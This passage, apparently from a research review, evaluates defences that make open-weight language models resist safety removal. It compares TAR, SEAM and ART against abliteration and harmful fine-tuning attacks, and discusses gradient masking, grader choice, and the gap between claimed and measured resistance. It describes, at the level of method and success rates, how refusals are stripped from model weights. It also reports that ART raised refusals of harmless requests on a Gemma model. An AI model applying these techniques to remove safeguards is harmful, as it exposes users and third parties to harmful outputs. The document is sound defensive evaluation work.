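Their proposed remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), is adversarial training against this one attack. During training, it abliterates a copy of the model at whichever layer makes harmful answers most likely. It then computes the gradient that makes those answers less likely and applies it to the original weights, the same shortcut that TAR uses. These are the success rates on BeaverTails requests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

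| Defence | Fine-tuning attack | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against abliteration but not against fine-tuning, so it had to be combined with TAR to weaken both attacks. On a small Gemma model, it also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 0% to 11%. The tests were fairly weak. The fine-tuning attack used a single learning rate, and only 100 of its 1,000 examples were harmful. The abliteration attack edited one layer at a time, just as ART's training does, so an attacker who edits every layer at once might do better.

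The figures for TAR are also inconsistent. Abliteration succeeded against it on 83% of BeaverTails requests in this experiment but on 26% in the main one. The two experiments used different models as graders, which may explain much of the gap. On HarmBench, abliteration's success rate against TAR is 33% in one table and 77% in another.

### Whether a gradient-free success reveals masking

When testing image models, a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient attack is a warning sign of gradient masking, because both search the same set of permitted images for the same kind of mistake. SEAM's failure against abliteration seems to fit this pattern.

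But abliteration also beat fine-tuning by 22 percentage points on the undefended model, where no defence could have masked anything. The two attacks have different targets, since abliteration removes refusals directly while 90% of the examples in this fine-tuning attack were for an unrelated task. Prefilling is even less comparable because it doesn't change the weights.

A better sign of masking would be a gap that grows when a developer adds the defence. In these results the gap is 22 points without a defence, 25 with SEAM and 33 with TAR, which is a weak hint of masking in TAR and almost no evidence of it in SEAM. It is more informative to watch the loss and gradients during a failed run, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR.

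### Are these problems too vague to test?

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, which researchers haven't solved after a decade of work. They point out that an attacker can change the input and the weights together when a model is meant to resist fine-tuning. The tester has to make sure that gradients are usable in a space that often has 1,000 times as many dimensions, and each additional training setting is another chance to make a mistake.

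"Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers use another model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the conclusion. Hossain and colleagues regraded their results with a different StrongREJECT grader. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76, and the published TAR model's average was only 0.41. That average makes TAR look much more useful than its worst-case score did. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand because automated graders can be fooled too.

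Attacks are easier to find on weights than on prompts, because weights can be adjusted gradually and words can't. Standard training software was enough to break all 21 models in TamperBench, whereas Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on prompts unreliable. On a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers, taken together, succeeded every time. Most of the difficulty falls on the defender, since one successful run is enough to show that a defence is weak, but a failed run provides little evidence about settings nobody tried.

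Experiments on released weights are also easier to repeat because the weights stay the same, whereas companies update closed models without notice. Rando and colleagues list reproducibility as a problem for research on jailbreaks but not for research on resistance to fine-tuning.

"Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate" considers the objection that the field only looks worse because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. It answers that researchers should say which of the two they are studying, and that scientific progress needs narrow problems with clear definitions. A test with a fixed number of harmful examples and a fixed amount of compute would be one such problem and would make defences easier to compare. But it would be a poor guide to whether a model is safe to release, because developers could tune a defence to pass it, as Booster's result against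 the weak attack shows.

### Claimed and measured resistance

Developers usually report much stronger resistance to fine-tuning than outsiders measure. Casper and colleagues found in March 2026 that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best defences tested by outside teams had held for only several hundred steps.

Part of that gap may come from comparing steps with examples. A fine-tuning step usually processes a batch of examples, so 300 steps with a batch size of 16 use 4,800 examples. But the gap remains when both sides count steps, as it did for the 5,000 steps that TAR's developers first claimed.

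Newer tests haven't raised the outside figure for how many steps a defence can withstand. In Rosati and colleagues' 2026 retest, even the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model withstood only 126 steps at the most effective learning rate. In Zloczower and colleagues' 72 longer runs, every defended model ended up more harmful than it began. TamperBench has no comparable number because it reports the highest score reached within 1,024 steps rather than how many steps the attack needed.

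The number of training steps an attack needs is a poor measure of protection. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $20 a run, a search of 40 trials would cost $800. Collecting the training data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how big. A developer's claim would be more useful if the developer reported the money, time and data that the cheapest successful attack required, including the failed runs.

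Few developers publish tests of whether their defences survive weight attacks. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a fine-tuning attack on it before release.
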